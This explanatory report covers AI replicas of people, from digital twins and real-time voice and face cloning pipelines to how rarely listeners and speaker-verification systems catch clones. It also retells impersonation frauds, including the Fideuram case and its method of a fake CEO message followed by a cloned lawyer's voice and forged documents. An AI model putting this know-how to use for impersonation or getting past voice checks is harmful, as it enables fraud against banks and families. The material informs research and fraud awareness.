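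Twins' opinions also match their political ideology more closely than people's do. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for twins given only demographic facts, and 0.38 for twins given interviews and survey answers. If a conservative supports one liberal policy because of something that happened in her family, her twin will therefore probably not support it.

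A twin can match a person's answer without having captured the belief behind it. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain direct answers to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to another four. For example, when a participant mentions being a student, the model infers that he or she has no supervisor at work. It can likewise predict an opinion from what people with similar lives usually think, even if the person holds that opinion for a reason that never came up in the interview. The difference appears when circumstances change and that reason no longer applies. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, similarly concludes that a low average error is not in itself evidence of individual behaviour. The problem is greatest when nobody can check with the person, as with a replica of someone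 who has died.

Another reason for caution is that two-hour interviews about their lives made the opinions of Park's participants easier to predict, but not what they did with money. The participants played five economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error in predicting these choices was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

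## How the parts are joined into a replica that converses

Suppose a student asks a replica of the teacher a question on a video call. In the most common design, a chain of separate programs produces the answer. Turn-detection software determines when the student has finished, and a speech recogniser converts the question into text. A language model that imitates the teacher writes a reply. A voice-cloning program reads it aloud, and a talking-head generator moves her face to match the sound. Finally, a player pairs each video frame with the matching sound and plays both at a steady rate.

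The stages overlap to save time. The system described in *Hi-Reco* (2025) splits the reply into segments and synthesises the next segment while it processes the first, so the user waits mainly for the beginning of the answer. *X-Talk* (2025) reports tests of another system and attributes most of the delay to writing the first sentence and turning it into speech.

### The delay in one turn

Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, drew up a delay budget for their open avatar system:

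| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Student's microphone, encoding and network | 114 ms |
| Detecting the end of the turn and transcribing | 300 ms |
| First output of the language model | 650 ms |
| Collecting the first sentence | 20 ms |
| First synthetic speech | 120 ms |
| Adding the moving face | 454 ms |
| Links between the avatar and voice services | 10 ms |
| Network, decoding and the student's loudspeaker | 89 ms |
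| Total | 1,757 ms |

They measured only the 454 milliseconds for the face, averaged over ten exchanges, and took most of the other figures from a published latency budget for voice systems. A commercial system measured as a whole was somewhat slower. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2.13 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the answer. The outside voice service, which listens, composes the reply and speaks it, took 1.42 seconds of that. The engineers ran these sessions themselves with synthetic speech, so real users may see different delays.

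People leave an average gap of 208 milliseconds between turns, according to a 2009 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The two avatars take about eight and ten times as long. People can answer so quickly because they prepare a reply while the other person is still talking, whereas most of the chain starts work only when the speaker stops. A replica doesn't need to match that speed to be usable. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) cites research in which delays below one second felt fluid and longer ones began to feel disruptive. Both avatars take longer than a second, and a faster face alone wouldn't fix this, since the first budget would still come to 1.3 seconds if the face took no time.

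Detecting when a speaker has finished is a particular problem. *X-Talk* waits for 500 milliseconds of silence, which its published delays don't include. This wait alone is more than twice the usual gap between turns in human conversation, but with a shorter one the replica would more often interrupt a student who had only paused to think.

### Models that go directly from speech to speech

Full-duplex speech models avoid the chain. They take in and produce sound continuously, so they can listen while they talk and learn from examples when to speak. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA that can do this in a cloned voice. Before the conversation, the model receives a written role and a short voice sample. The sample goes on the model's own speech channel, as if the model had already been talking, and the model continues in the same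 voice. The released version reached a speaker similarity of 0.65, while four models without voice cloning scored 0.10 or less.

Speed is of little use if the model speaks at the wrong moment. Roy and colleagues also measured how often models answered a finished turn and how often they wrongly started talking during a pause, here in artificially made recordings:

| Model | Delay before answering | Answered a finished turn | Spoke during a pause |
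|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, experimental version | 0.07 s | 99% | 58% |
| PersonaPlex, released version | 0.17 s | 91% | 36% |
| Moshi, the model PersonaPlex builds on | 0.27 s | 94% | 99% |
| Gemini, from Google | 1.30 s | 66% | 26% |

*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) calls the trade-off between answering quickly and handling pauses well fundamental. It compares two versions of one model, trained with and without Fisher, a collection of fast-paced telephone conversations. The version trained with Fisher answered sooner but handled pauses less well. The released PersonaPlex was also trained on Fisher, yet it mistook fewer pauses for the end of a turn than the experimental version did. Roy and colleagues also changed other training data, so their result is weaker evidence of Fisher's effect. *DuplexSLA* (2026) provides better evidence against a fixed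 trade-off, reporting a delay of about 0.3 seconds with 94% accuracy on ordinary turns and pauses combined. It concludes that models have to be trained on pauses explicitly.

A chain loses the student's tone of voice when it converts the question to text, while a direct model can keep it. But the chain has a practical advantage for a replica of a particular person, because engineers can choose the strongest language model available, supply it with the teacher's archive, and check the text before the clone reads it aloud.

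Some newer models also generate the face and the voice together. *JAVIS* (2026) describes one that keeps them closely synchronised by deriving both from a single internal representation, instead of animating the face after the speech is made. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a single transformer that takes in and produces text, sound and video in units of 160 milliseconds. It reports a delay of about 550 milliseconds, of which 350 milliseconds are an allowance for network delay. This figure is not comparable with the 2.13 seconds above, because it measures how fast the model can react once a unit of the user's sound or video reaches it, and excludes any silence the model waits through before answering.

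### Making video before the sentence is finished

A streaming video model generates a few frames at a time, using the speech for those frames and the frames it has already made. AVTR-1 makes five frames, or 200 milliseconds of video, in each round. Its network receives the speech for those 200 milliseconds and for the 205 that follow, so it never needs the whole sentence. The resulting delay has four parts:

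T = T_wait + T_pad + T_chunk + T_lead

The first piece of speech waits up to 200 milliseconds for the next round to begin. If the piece is short, the program adds between 5 and 205 milliseconds of silence in front of it. The speech then waits a full 200-millisecond round while it moves from "next" to "current", and the program allows 100 milliseconds to draw the first frame. With one voice service, these four delays averaged 110, 45, 200 and 99 milliseconds, for a total of 454. A faster graphics chip could reduce only the drawing time.

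The same scheduling keeps the avatar from stopping as soon as the student interrupts. It first finishes the speech it has already committed to, which took just under 0.4 seconds on average with AVTR-1 and a median of 0.78 seconds with Runway's system. AVTR-1 then reports how much of the reply it played, so that the voice service can delete the unheard part from its record of the conversation.

A high frame rate therefore doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The faster of two versions of *LeapTalk* generates up to 200 frames a second on one H200, a data-centre graphics chip, and the more detailed version up to 55. On an older A100 chip, the system makes a chunk of 33 frames, or 1.32 seconds of video, in 0.27 seconds. Playback is smooth whenever a chunk takes less time to make than to watch. But the model needs the speech for the whole chunk before it can start, and if that speech arrives no faster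 than speaking pace, the wait is more than a second. Chunks of nine frames need only 0.36 seconds of speech, but they lower the frame rate from 105 to 45 frames a second.

### Why errors build up in long sessions

Long generated videos drift because each chunk carries over errors from the one before. The model has never learned to correct these errors because in training it usually continued from real frames.

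LeapTalk's remedy is to start every chunk from the original photograph instead of from random noise. During training, the network sees mixtures of the photograph I and the correct frame X₁:

Xₜ = (1 − t) · I + t · X₁ + √(t(1 − t)) · ε

Here ε is random noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The mixture is the photograph at t = 0 and the finished frame at t = 1, and noise is present only in between. The photograph already shows whose face it is, so the network has to learn how the face moves. It makes the whole change in a single step. In a test without this feature, the face drifted and a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose from 21 to 217.

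Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar-Forever*, train a model to recover from its own mistakes. They damage an early chunk of a training video, for example with blur or noise, and let the model generate four more chunks from it, so that the damage spreads as it would in use. They adjust the weights only after this, by comparing the model's prediction for the next chunk with the real video. They train the model to generate quickly in a separate step, then add the two sets of weight changes together. On 30-second videos, adding the recovery training lowered a measure of picture difference from 39.5 to 35.0.

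Avatar-Forever has 22 billion weights and produces 27.2 frames a second on one H100 chip, just above the usual 25. Twenty volunteers rated its 30-second videos 76 out of 100 overall, and the best rival's 60. The team also shows a continuous video of more than 11 minutes without visible drift. One video isn't enough to establish how often long sessions fail, and its soundtrack came from a recording, so it didn't test how the system handles the interruptions and silences of a real conversation.

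### How a replica appears to listen

While the student talks, the teacher's face should do something other than freeze. Matching lips to speech requires the sound of that exact moment, but a nod or a smile may respond to something said seconds earlier. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monologue*, build this difference into the network's attention. Each of its parallel attention units, called heads, subtracts a penalty for sound that is far away in time:

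penalty = α · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

where d is the distance in time steps, α the maximum penalty and σ the width of the head's view. At a distance of two steps, a narrow head with σ = 1 applies 86% of the maximum penalty and a wide head with σ = 20 only 0.5%. The narrow heads can follow the lips while the wide ones follow the conversation. The network receives the sound of both speakers at once, so it can also handle moments when they talk over each other.

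*EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) uses a simpler method, which supplies one stream of sound and labels every frame +1 for speaking or −1 for listening. The label depends only on the sound's source, with the language model's voice counted as speaking and sound from the microphone as listening. This reduced a common fault in which the avatar opens its mouth while the other person talks. The full system animates a 3D head at 59 frames a second on one RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. In a study, 22 participants preferred how its avatar listened to how three rivals did in 70–87% of comparisons, though these figures include ties. However, the scheduler drops microphone input while the avatar has speech to deliver, so the face cannot react to a student who murmurs agreement or disapproval.

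Zhang and colleagues argue that networks with two streams of sound don't suit live use, because they need the user's future reaction as input for the period they are generating. AVTR-1, however, runs live with both streams and needs only about 0.2 seconds of look-ahead.

A face that nods plausibly may still be ignoring the speaker. To test this, Kravtsov and colleagues predicted listeners' movements twice, first from their own past behaviour and the speaker's movements, and then with the speaker's voice added:

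gain = log(error without the voice / error with the voice)

They subtracted the gain that remained when they shifted the speaker's behaviour to the wrong time. On 184 recorded pairs of speakers and listeners, real listeners scored 0.72 ten-thousandths and AVTR-1 scored 0.57. Two other systems that heard both sides also scored reliably above zero, but four that heard only their own side did not. But one of those four, SoulX Pro, beat all the systems that heard both sides on several older measures of listening, which compare generated movements with real ones. The new score is tiny even for real people, and it shows only that movements depend on the other person's voice, not whether the teacher would have nodded at that point.

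### When a human operator speaks through the replica

The replicas described so far compose their own answers. In live impersonation, a human operator speaks and moves, and software replaces the operator's voice or face with the target's during the call. The software uses voice conversion for the sound and either a face swap or a system such as SpiD for the picture. SpiD makes a photograph of the target copy the operator's movements.

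Live impersonation needs no speech recogniser or language model, which removes the largest sources of delay, although conversion adds some. The human operator decides when to speak and can handle unexpected questions, which makes the technique useful to both actors and fraudsters. However, the operator's accent usually remains, and the operator has to supply the target's knowledge and choice of words, which an autonomous replica takes from recordings and messages.

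### Uses to which the person has agreed

A replica for someone who is losing their speech needs only the last part of the chain. The person types or selects a sentence, and a voice clone made from earlier recordings reads it aloud. Cloning systems copy slurred speech poorly, so a patient has good reason to make these recordings before the illness affects their speech.

Cloning can also help software understand people whose speech is already impaired. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of eight people with dysarthria, a weakness or poor coordination of the muscles used for speech. Seven had cerebral palsy and one had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The researchers cloned each voice from one sentence of about seven seconds and trained a speech recogniser on 15 hours of the cloned speech. Its word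 error rate on real recordings fell from 31.6% to 26.0%, compared with 24.4% after training on real speech from the same collection. Errors fell from 82% to 64% for the most severely affected speaker, but rose from 24% to 33% for the one speaker with moderate dysarthria. The researchers deliberately kept the impairment in the clones and used them only as training material, so the results are not evidence that cloning can restore a voice.

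Dubbing a film or lecture in the speaker's own voice uses most of the same parts without the time pressure. Software transcribes and translates the speech, a voice clone reads the translation, and a lip-editing program redraws the mouth. The weak point is cross-lingual cloning, which tends to keep the voice but lose some of the words, so someone who knows the target language needs to check the result.

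A teacher might agree to an avatar that answers questions about her lessons. *ALIVE* (2025) describes such a system, which searches the instructor's lecture material and bases its answers on what it finds. The language model takes one to two seconds to write a paragraph, and the talking head takes three to six seconds per segment, so the system suits a student who has paused a recording better than one who wants a conversation. In tests, the answers stayed close to the instructor's explanations, but that doesn't show whether students learn more from the avatar than from reading the same text.

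At work, a cloned voice can answer customers or stand in for an executive. Roy and colleagues tested the experimental PersonaPlex on 350 customer-service questions across 50 roles, such as an agent for a health insurer. Another language model rated its answers 4.5 on average, compared with 4.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Moshi. Those questions tested whether a model followed a written role, but an executive's avatar that answers staff freely also has to predict what one particular person would say, which digital twins do only imperfectly. An avatar that reads a text the executive has approved avoids this problem.

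## How often listeners, viewers and voice checks accept a clone

Researchers test separately whether a voice clone sounds human and whether it sounds like the person it copies, because a clone can succeed at one and fail at the other. In a naturalness test, listeners hear one recording and decide whether a person or a program produced it. In an identity test, they hear two recordings and decide whether the same person is speaking in both.

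Whether a cloned voice must resemble a specific person depends on its use. A scammer posing as a tax official only needs a voice that sounds human, while one posing as a relative also needs to sound like that relative. A patient who has her voice cloned before she loses it wants her family to recognize it as hers.

### Does it sound human?

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played single clips of real or synthetic speech, in English or Mandarin, to about half of their 529 participants, who correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the real ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the experiment used a speech generator that was already old and only one speaker per language.

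Commercial cloning services made clones harder to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs. Their 300 listeners recognised 61% of the clones as synthetic and 67% of the real voices as real.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference between clones and real voices. They used the same service to clone 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. One group of 50 listeners heard only clones and real recordings, while another 50 also heard synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular.

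| Experiment | Synthetic speech recognised | Real speech recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | 73% | 68% | 70% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones when generic voices were included | 30% | 72% | 51% |

An average can hide a habit of answering "human" to everything, so researchers also calculate a sensitivity score:

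d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of synthetic voices that they call human, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. If the shares are equal, d′ is 0 and the listeners cannot tell the voices apart. In the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human, which gives a d′ of 0.10. A separate group that heard generic voices instead of clones scored 1.30.

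Better technology does not explain all the differences in the table, since Barrington's and Lavan's teams both used ElevenLabs. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings and regenerated any clone that had audible faults. They therefore tested the clones under ideal conditions, without some of the signs that might have helped listeners recognise a real person.

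The lowest score comes from a test with simulated scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 such calls, half spoken by people and half by a program, to 22 Americans. The listeners classified 37.5% correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" answers as mistakes. Someone who guessed on three quarters of the clips and answered "unsure" on the rest would also average 37.5%, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. The d′ of about 0 is better evidence that the listeners could not tell the two kinds of voice apart.

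Even this result comes from only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and other voices could have produced a very different score. The 22 listeners made 352 judgments, and individual listeners got between 2 and 14 of the 16 clips right. The synthetic voices were stock voices from a commercial service and did not imitate anyone, so the experiment did not test likeness.

When explaining their answers, many listeners cited pauses, breaths and an occasional "um" as signs of a person, but Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the people and the program. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

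### Does it sound like the same person?

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), from Northwestern University, is the largest identity test so far. It includes 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures who speak American English. Each listener heard a fixed reference recording of a speaker, then a second recording, and answered whether both came from the same person. The clones came from Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system.

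| Second recording | Pairs | Listeners answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the reference recording | 100 | 91% |
| A different real recording of the speaker | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 400 | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 400 | 27% |
| A blend of two speakers' clones | 8,100 | 38% |

Tang and Groh emphasise that listeners rejected a clone as a different person in 41% of responses. But listeners also rejected 31% of real recordings of the right person, because people's voices vary between occasions and strangers find them hard to match. The clones therefore added only 10 percentage points to the rejections. The comparison is fair because Tang and Groh made each clone from the same real recording that they used in the matching real pair.

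Listeners also accepted 26% of real recordings of other people, who were of the same sex and age group as the reference speaker and had a similar accent. If 26% counts as no likeness and 69% as a perfect one, the clones' 59% is about three quarters of the way between them.

Delivery may explain part of the remaining gap. The real recordings were excerpts from interviews and podcasts, whereas the clones spoke unrelated sentences taken at random from podcast transcripts. A listener may have rejected a clone with the right timbre because it sounded like someone reading aloud.

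Results also varied widely around the average from clone to clone. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners heard a different person, and for another 16% they were evenly split. Each pair received only about ten judgments, so some of this variation is due to chance. The ten most active listeners supplied 30% of the judgments in the study, so the results depend more on a few people than the total of 1,290 suggests.

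Barrington and colleagues obtained a much higher acceptance rate. In their identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings without being told that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs containing a clone and its source (the paper's summary figure is about 80%), 100% of pairs of real recordings of one person, and 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices.

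The choice of recordings probably explains much of the difference from VIPBench. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project through the same web application, while the VIPBench recordings came from separate public appearances. This made real recordings, and the clones made from them, easier to match in Barrington's test. The 91% that VIPBench reports for two parts of one recording supports this explanation. Clones trailed real recordings by 17 points in Barrington's test and by 10 in VIPBench. The two studies used different cloning systems and calculated their averages differently, so these gaps do not show which system makes the better likeness.

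Both results mean that a stranger who has heard the teacher once would usually accept a good clone of her voice in a call from someone claiming to be her. Neither result gives the chance that a particular clone will succeed, which depends on the recording, the system and the listener.

### Faces and video

Research on faces has mostly tested whether they look real, not whether they look like a particular person. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. In the preprint of their review, *As good as chance*, the 86,155 participants were 55.5% accurate overall, with 62% accuracy for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The audio figure is based on only eight results, and its uncertainty range of 38% to 83% is too wide to show whether listeners do better than guessing.

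Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found a similar average in a newer review of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* Across 36 studies with 13,197 participants, accuracy was 56.1%, which was reliably better than chance but of little practical use. People were better at recognising real faces than fake ones.

Many image experiments use faces of people who do not exist. For example, in *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 students a mix of photographs and generated faces. These tests cannot show whether a viewer would accept a generated picture as a particular real person.

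How well viewers detect fake video varies with the quality of the fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite studies in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, and another in which viewers detected 71% of the "easy" deepfakes but only 25% of the "very difficult" ones.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) used real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump to study what viewers rely on to spot fakes. In one experiment, some fake videos had an actor's voice and others had a synthetic voice from a program trained on the presidents' voices. Viewers recognised 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

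In another experiment, 1,006 people judged whether speeches were real or fake. They were correct for 58% of transcripts, 62% of silent videos with subtitles, 65% of audio clips and 74% of videos with sound. Adding video to the audio therefore gave people more chances to notice a fault, at least with the lip-editing software of the time.

Real footage can also make a fake voice more convincing. Groh and colleagues found that listeners recognized an actor's imitation of the president as an actor's voice about 85% of the time when they heard it alone, but only about 75% of the time when it was paired with real footage of the president.

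### Familiarity, warning and training

Most listeners in VIPBench were judging strangers. After each pair, Tang and Groh asked who the first speaker was, and listeners could not pick the right name 78% of the time. Earlier research that Tang and Groh review found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for different people, so the teacher's friends should accept real recordings of her more readily than strangers do. Her friends may also notice when a clone lacks her usual pauses or emphasis, but VIPBench does not report separate acceptance rates for clones of familiar speakers.

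In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed research on what affects people's judgments of deepfakes. The influences they list include familiarity with the person, analytical thinking and the quality of the fake.

Familiarity offers less protection when people have no reason to suspect a fake. In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues did not mention deepfakes in the instructions. They showed 200 people speeches by Biden and Trump and asked, "What comes to mind?" They then counted how many answers expressed a suspicion that the speech was fabricated:

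| Form of the speech | Suspected when fabricated | Suspected when real |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 32% | 6% |

People raised suspicions about fake audio only slightly more often than about real audio, even though the two presidents' voices are among the best known in the world. Most other experiments tell participants to look for fakes, so they probably overstate how often people would notice one in daily life. But real calls can give listeners other clues, such as an odd request or an unfamiliar number.

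Warning people about fakes can also make them doubt genuine recordings. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in several experiments. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but 62% when the others were clones. The researchers suggest that convincing clones led listeners to second-guess themselves.

Some groups may be more vulnerable than others. Sun and colleagues describe a large online game in which native speakers detected fake speech better than non-native speakers, younger players did better than older ones, and IT experience made no difference. In Groh and colleagues' unprompted test, people in their thirties suspected 43% of the deepfakes, compared with 20% for those aged 60 or over. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the age groups were small.

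Training has produced modest gains at best. Mai and colleagues played five examples of synthetic speech to half of their participants before the test, which raised a confidence-weighted measure of accuracy by less than four percentage points. Replaying the clips or spending longer on the task did not help. In the scam-call experiment, people who had had cybersecurity training got an average of 6.4 of 16 clips right, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

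*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains began to respond differently to real and synthetic voices, but the listeners still could not tell the voices apart. Results in the reviews are somewhat more encouraging. In experiments that tried to improve detection, average accuracy was 65% in the review by Diel and colleagues and 62% in the review by Stockner and colleagues. Diel's figure includes experiments in which software helped the participants, so it does not measure the effect of training alone.

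Hearing real and synthetic speech side by side helps listeners spot the fake more than practice does. When Mai and colleagues played both versions of the same sentence, participants picked the fake 86% of the time, but a person answering the phone hears only one version.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. They base this on a follow-up with 30 listeners, whose median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading a script, 77% for unscripted answers and 83% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the experiment could not separate the effects of length and spontaneity. All the clones were text-to-speech recordings, so the advice may not help against live impersonation, in which a human operator answers the questions.

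### How a voice check decides

Banks and makers of smart speakers use automatic speaker verification to recognise people by their voices. When a customer enrols, the software converts a recording into a speaker embedding. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, it makes an embedding of the new recording and calculates the cosine similarity between the two. It accepts the caller if

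cos(e_enrolled, e_caller) ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose θ is 0.6. A call from the teacher with a similarity of 0.7 passes, and a call from a stranger with 0.2 fails. A clone of her voice that reaches 0.7 also passes. Raising θ to 0.75 would stop the clone, but it would also lock out the teacher on that occasion.

A voice check distinguishes between people, and a clone is designed to sound like the right person. Developers grade clones on the same kind of similarity score that these checks use, and on read speech some clones already score higher than a second real recording of the person. Where that happens, any threshold strict enough to keep the clones out also rejects many customers.

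VIPBench indicates how often a speaker-recognition model would accept a clone. Tang and Groh tested several models against speaker labels that treat a clone as the person it copies. The best four had equal error rates below 2%. The dataset contains 900 same-speaker pairs, including the 400 with clones. If the error rate covers all of them, each of these four models rejected fewer than 18 pairs and so accepted more than 95% of the clones, compared with 59% for listeners.

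That calculation does not show how often any bank would accept a clone. It used four publicly available research models and recordings from interviews and podcasts, not telephone calls. A bank may also set a stricter threshold or require other proof of identity. Encoders differ too, so a clone that passes one check may fail another.

The models also gave synthetic voices higher similarity scores than listeners' answers justified. Tang and Groh used the real pairs to estimate how often listeners answer "same" at each level of similarity, then applied that estimate to clones and blended voices. At high similarity scores, listeners accepted synthetic voices less often than real recordings with the same score. This held for all eleven models, although the synthetic voices in this comparison came from a single company's system.

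Tang and Groh propose training voice checks on listeners' judgments, so that they can flag clones that people would hear as a different person. This would catch only the less convincing clones. A check that judged voices exactly as listeners do would still accept a clone 59% of the time and turn away the real customer 31% of the time. A bank therefore also needs a detector, which judges whether the sound is synthetic regardless of whose voice it resembles.

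## Fraud by impersonation

Swindlers posed as relatives, officials and company directors long before anyone could clone a voice. The swindler typically claims to have authority or to be in trouble, asks for money urgently and gives the victim a reason not to tell anyone. A caller who didn't sound like the right person gave the victim good reason for doubt. A clone removes that reason, and it also gives the victim grounds to believe the rest of the story, because people are used to recognising one another by voice.

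These frauds rely on more than the clone. Urgency leaves victims little time to check, secrecy keeps away colleagues or relatives who might object, and forged documents make an odd request look routine. Victims are also unlikely to be listening for a fake. Groh and colleagues found that people who haven't been warned rarely suspect fabricated audio, even of a famous voice.

### The Fideuram case

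Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded its chairman, Paolo Molesini, to arrange transfers of €95 million ($108 million) to foreign accounts, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

It began with a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. According to *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which retells the events from a seizure decree of the Court of Milan, the message came from a different number from the one Molesini had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references convinced him. The impostor said the group was urgently buying an international bank and the deal had to go through Fideuram in secret, because a leak would ruin it. Il Post's *La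 truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. The amount was also plausible, since Fideuram manages €450 billion.

Molesini then received a call from someone who claimed to head the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman. He knew the real lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Reuters' sources say the fraudsters had cloned it with AI, and Il Post gives the same explanation, citing *Corriere della Sera*, which broke the story. Neither report says whether a person spoke through the clone or a program read out typed sentences.

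According to Williams, the false lawyer also supplied a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. Meanwhile, someone posing as the chief executive sent Fideuram's head of finance his own WhatsApp message, telling him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini's request then seemed to confirm the message.

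To the two men, the message, the call and the documents looked like separate confirmations, but all three came from the fraudsters, so their agreement was very little evidence that they were genuine. If the three checks had been independent, and each had a one in five chance of missing a fraud, all three would have missed it in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases.

Eleven transfers left Fideuram in three days:

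| Date | Transfers | Amount | Destination | Recovered or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €5.0 million | A Portuguese company | €13.1 million of all the money sent to Portuguese companies |
| 24 February | 6 | €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies | (included above) |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.6 million | A company's account in Hong Kong | All of it |

These figures are Williams's, except the amount for 24 February, which is the €95.18 million total minus the other payments. They put the missing amount at about €39.5 million, as does La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Reuters' sources say roughly €53 million came back and €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the total unexplained.

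Timing probably explains why the bank in Hong Kong returned all the money, while only a quarter of the money sent to Portugal could be blocked. The Hong Kong payments left on the day the fraud was discovered, and the Portuguese payments had left one or two days before. Much of the remaining Portuguese money passed through other accounts and into cryptocurrency.

Accounts differ on who first noticed a problem. Reuters credits Fideuram with quickly detecting irregularities. Williams reports that the Portuguese bank Banco BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the payments looked suspicious, and that Fideuram's internal checks then exposed the fraud. If Williams is right, the first doubts came from a bank whose staff had not heard the story or the voice.

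Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Prosecutors in Milan are investigating a foreign national, whom they found by tracing some of the money to an online casino account. Williams notes that a man with the same name as the man under investigation was sentenced to 43 months in prison in the United States in 2018. He had belonged to a ring that took in over a million dollars by posing as executives and persuading employees to pay for supposedly secret takeovers. The shared name doesn't prove that they are the same man, but the older case shows that much the same story worked before convincing voice clones were easy to make.

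### Other false executives

In the best-known early case, in 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred about €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his superior at the German parent company. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI.

In 2024, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in Hong Kong. Il Post, which describes the victim as a financial institution and doesn't name it, reports that an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then dispelled his suspicion in a video conference they had set up, where a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request. Molesini also had a warning sign, the unfamiliar number, before the false lawyer called.

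In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters imitated the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered, but most victims don't get theirs back.

American prosecutors say one group used this method repeatedly. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports on an indictment unsealed in Manhattan in November 2026, which accuses three people of defrauding companies of more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three imitated a chief executive's voice or image in calls to an employee, asked for help with a confidential transaction, and then referred the employee to lawyers at large international firms, whom they also impersonated.

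The six losses that ABC News lists range from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, and add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The accused were arrested in Spain and Britain and are awaiting extradition, so no court has yet tested the evidence. The alleged method closely resembles the one used against Fideuram, with a false chief executive followed by a false lawyer, but ABC News doesn't connect the two cases.

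### Calls to families and false endorsements

Frauds against families use the same technique on a smaller scale. In a distress scam, also called a grandparent scam, the caller poses as a relative who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. If the teacher's mother gets such a call in her daughter's voice, she may overlook small flaws in it, because she would expect a frightened person to sound different from usual. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), scammers now also imitate other relatives and close friends in various emergencies. In December 2025, the FBI warned of virtual kidnappings, in which criminals demand a ransom for someone they haven't kidnapped and send altered media as proof that the person is alive.

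Fraudsters can make a false investment endorsement without knowing anything about the victims. They clone a celebrity or a well-known executive, whose interviews provide plenty of reference recordings, and a single video can reach thousands of people. These endorsements appear on social media and in video calls, often to promote an investment club.

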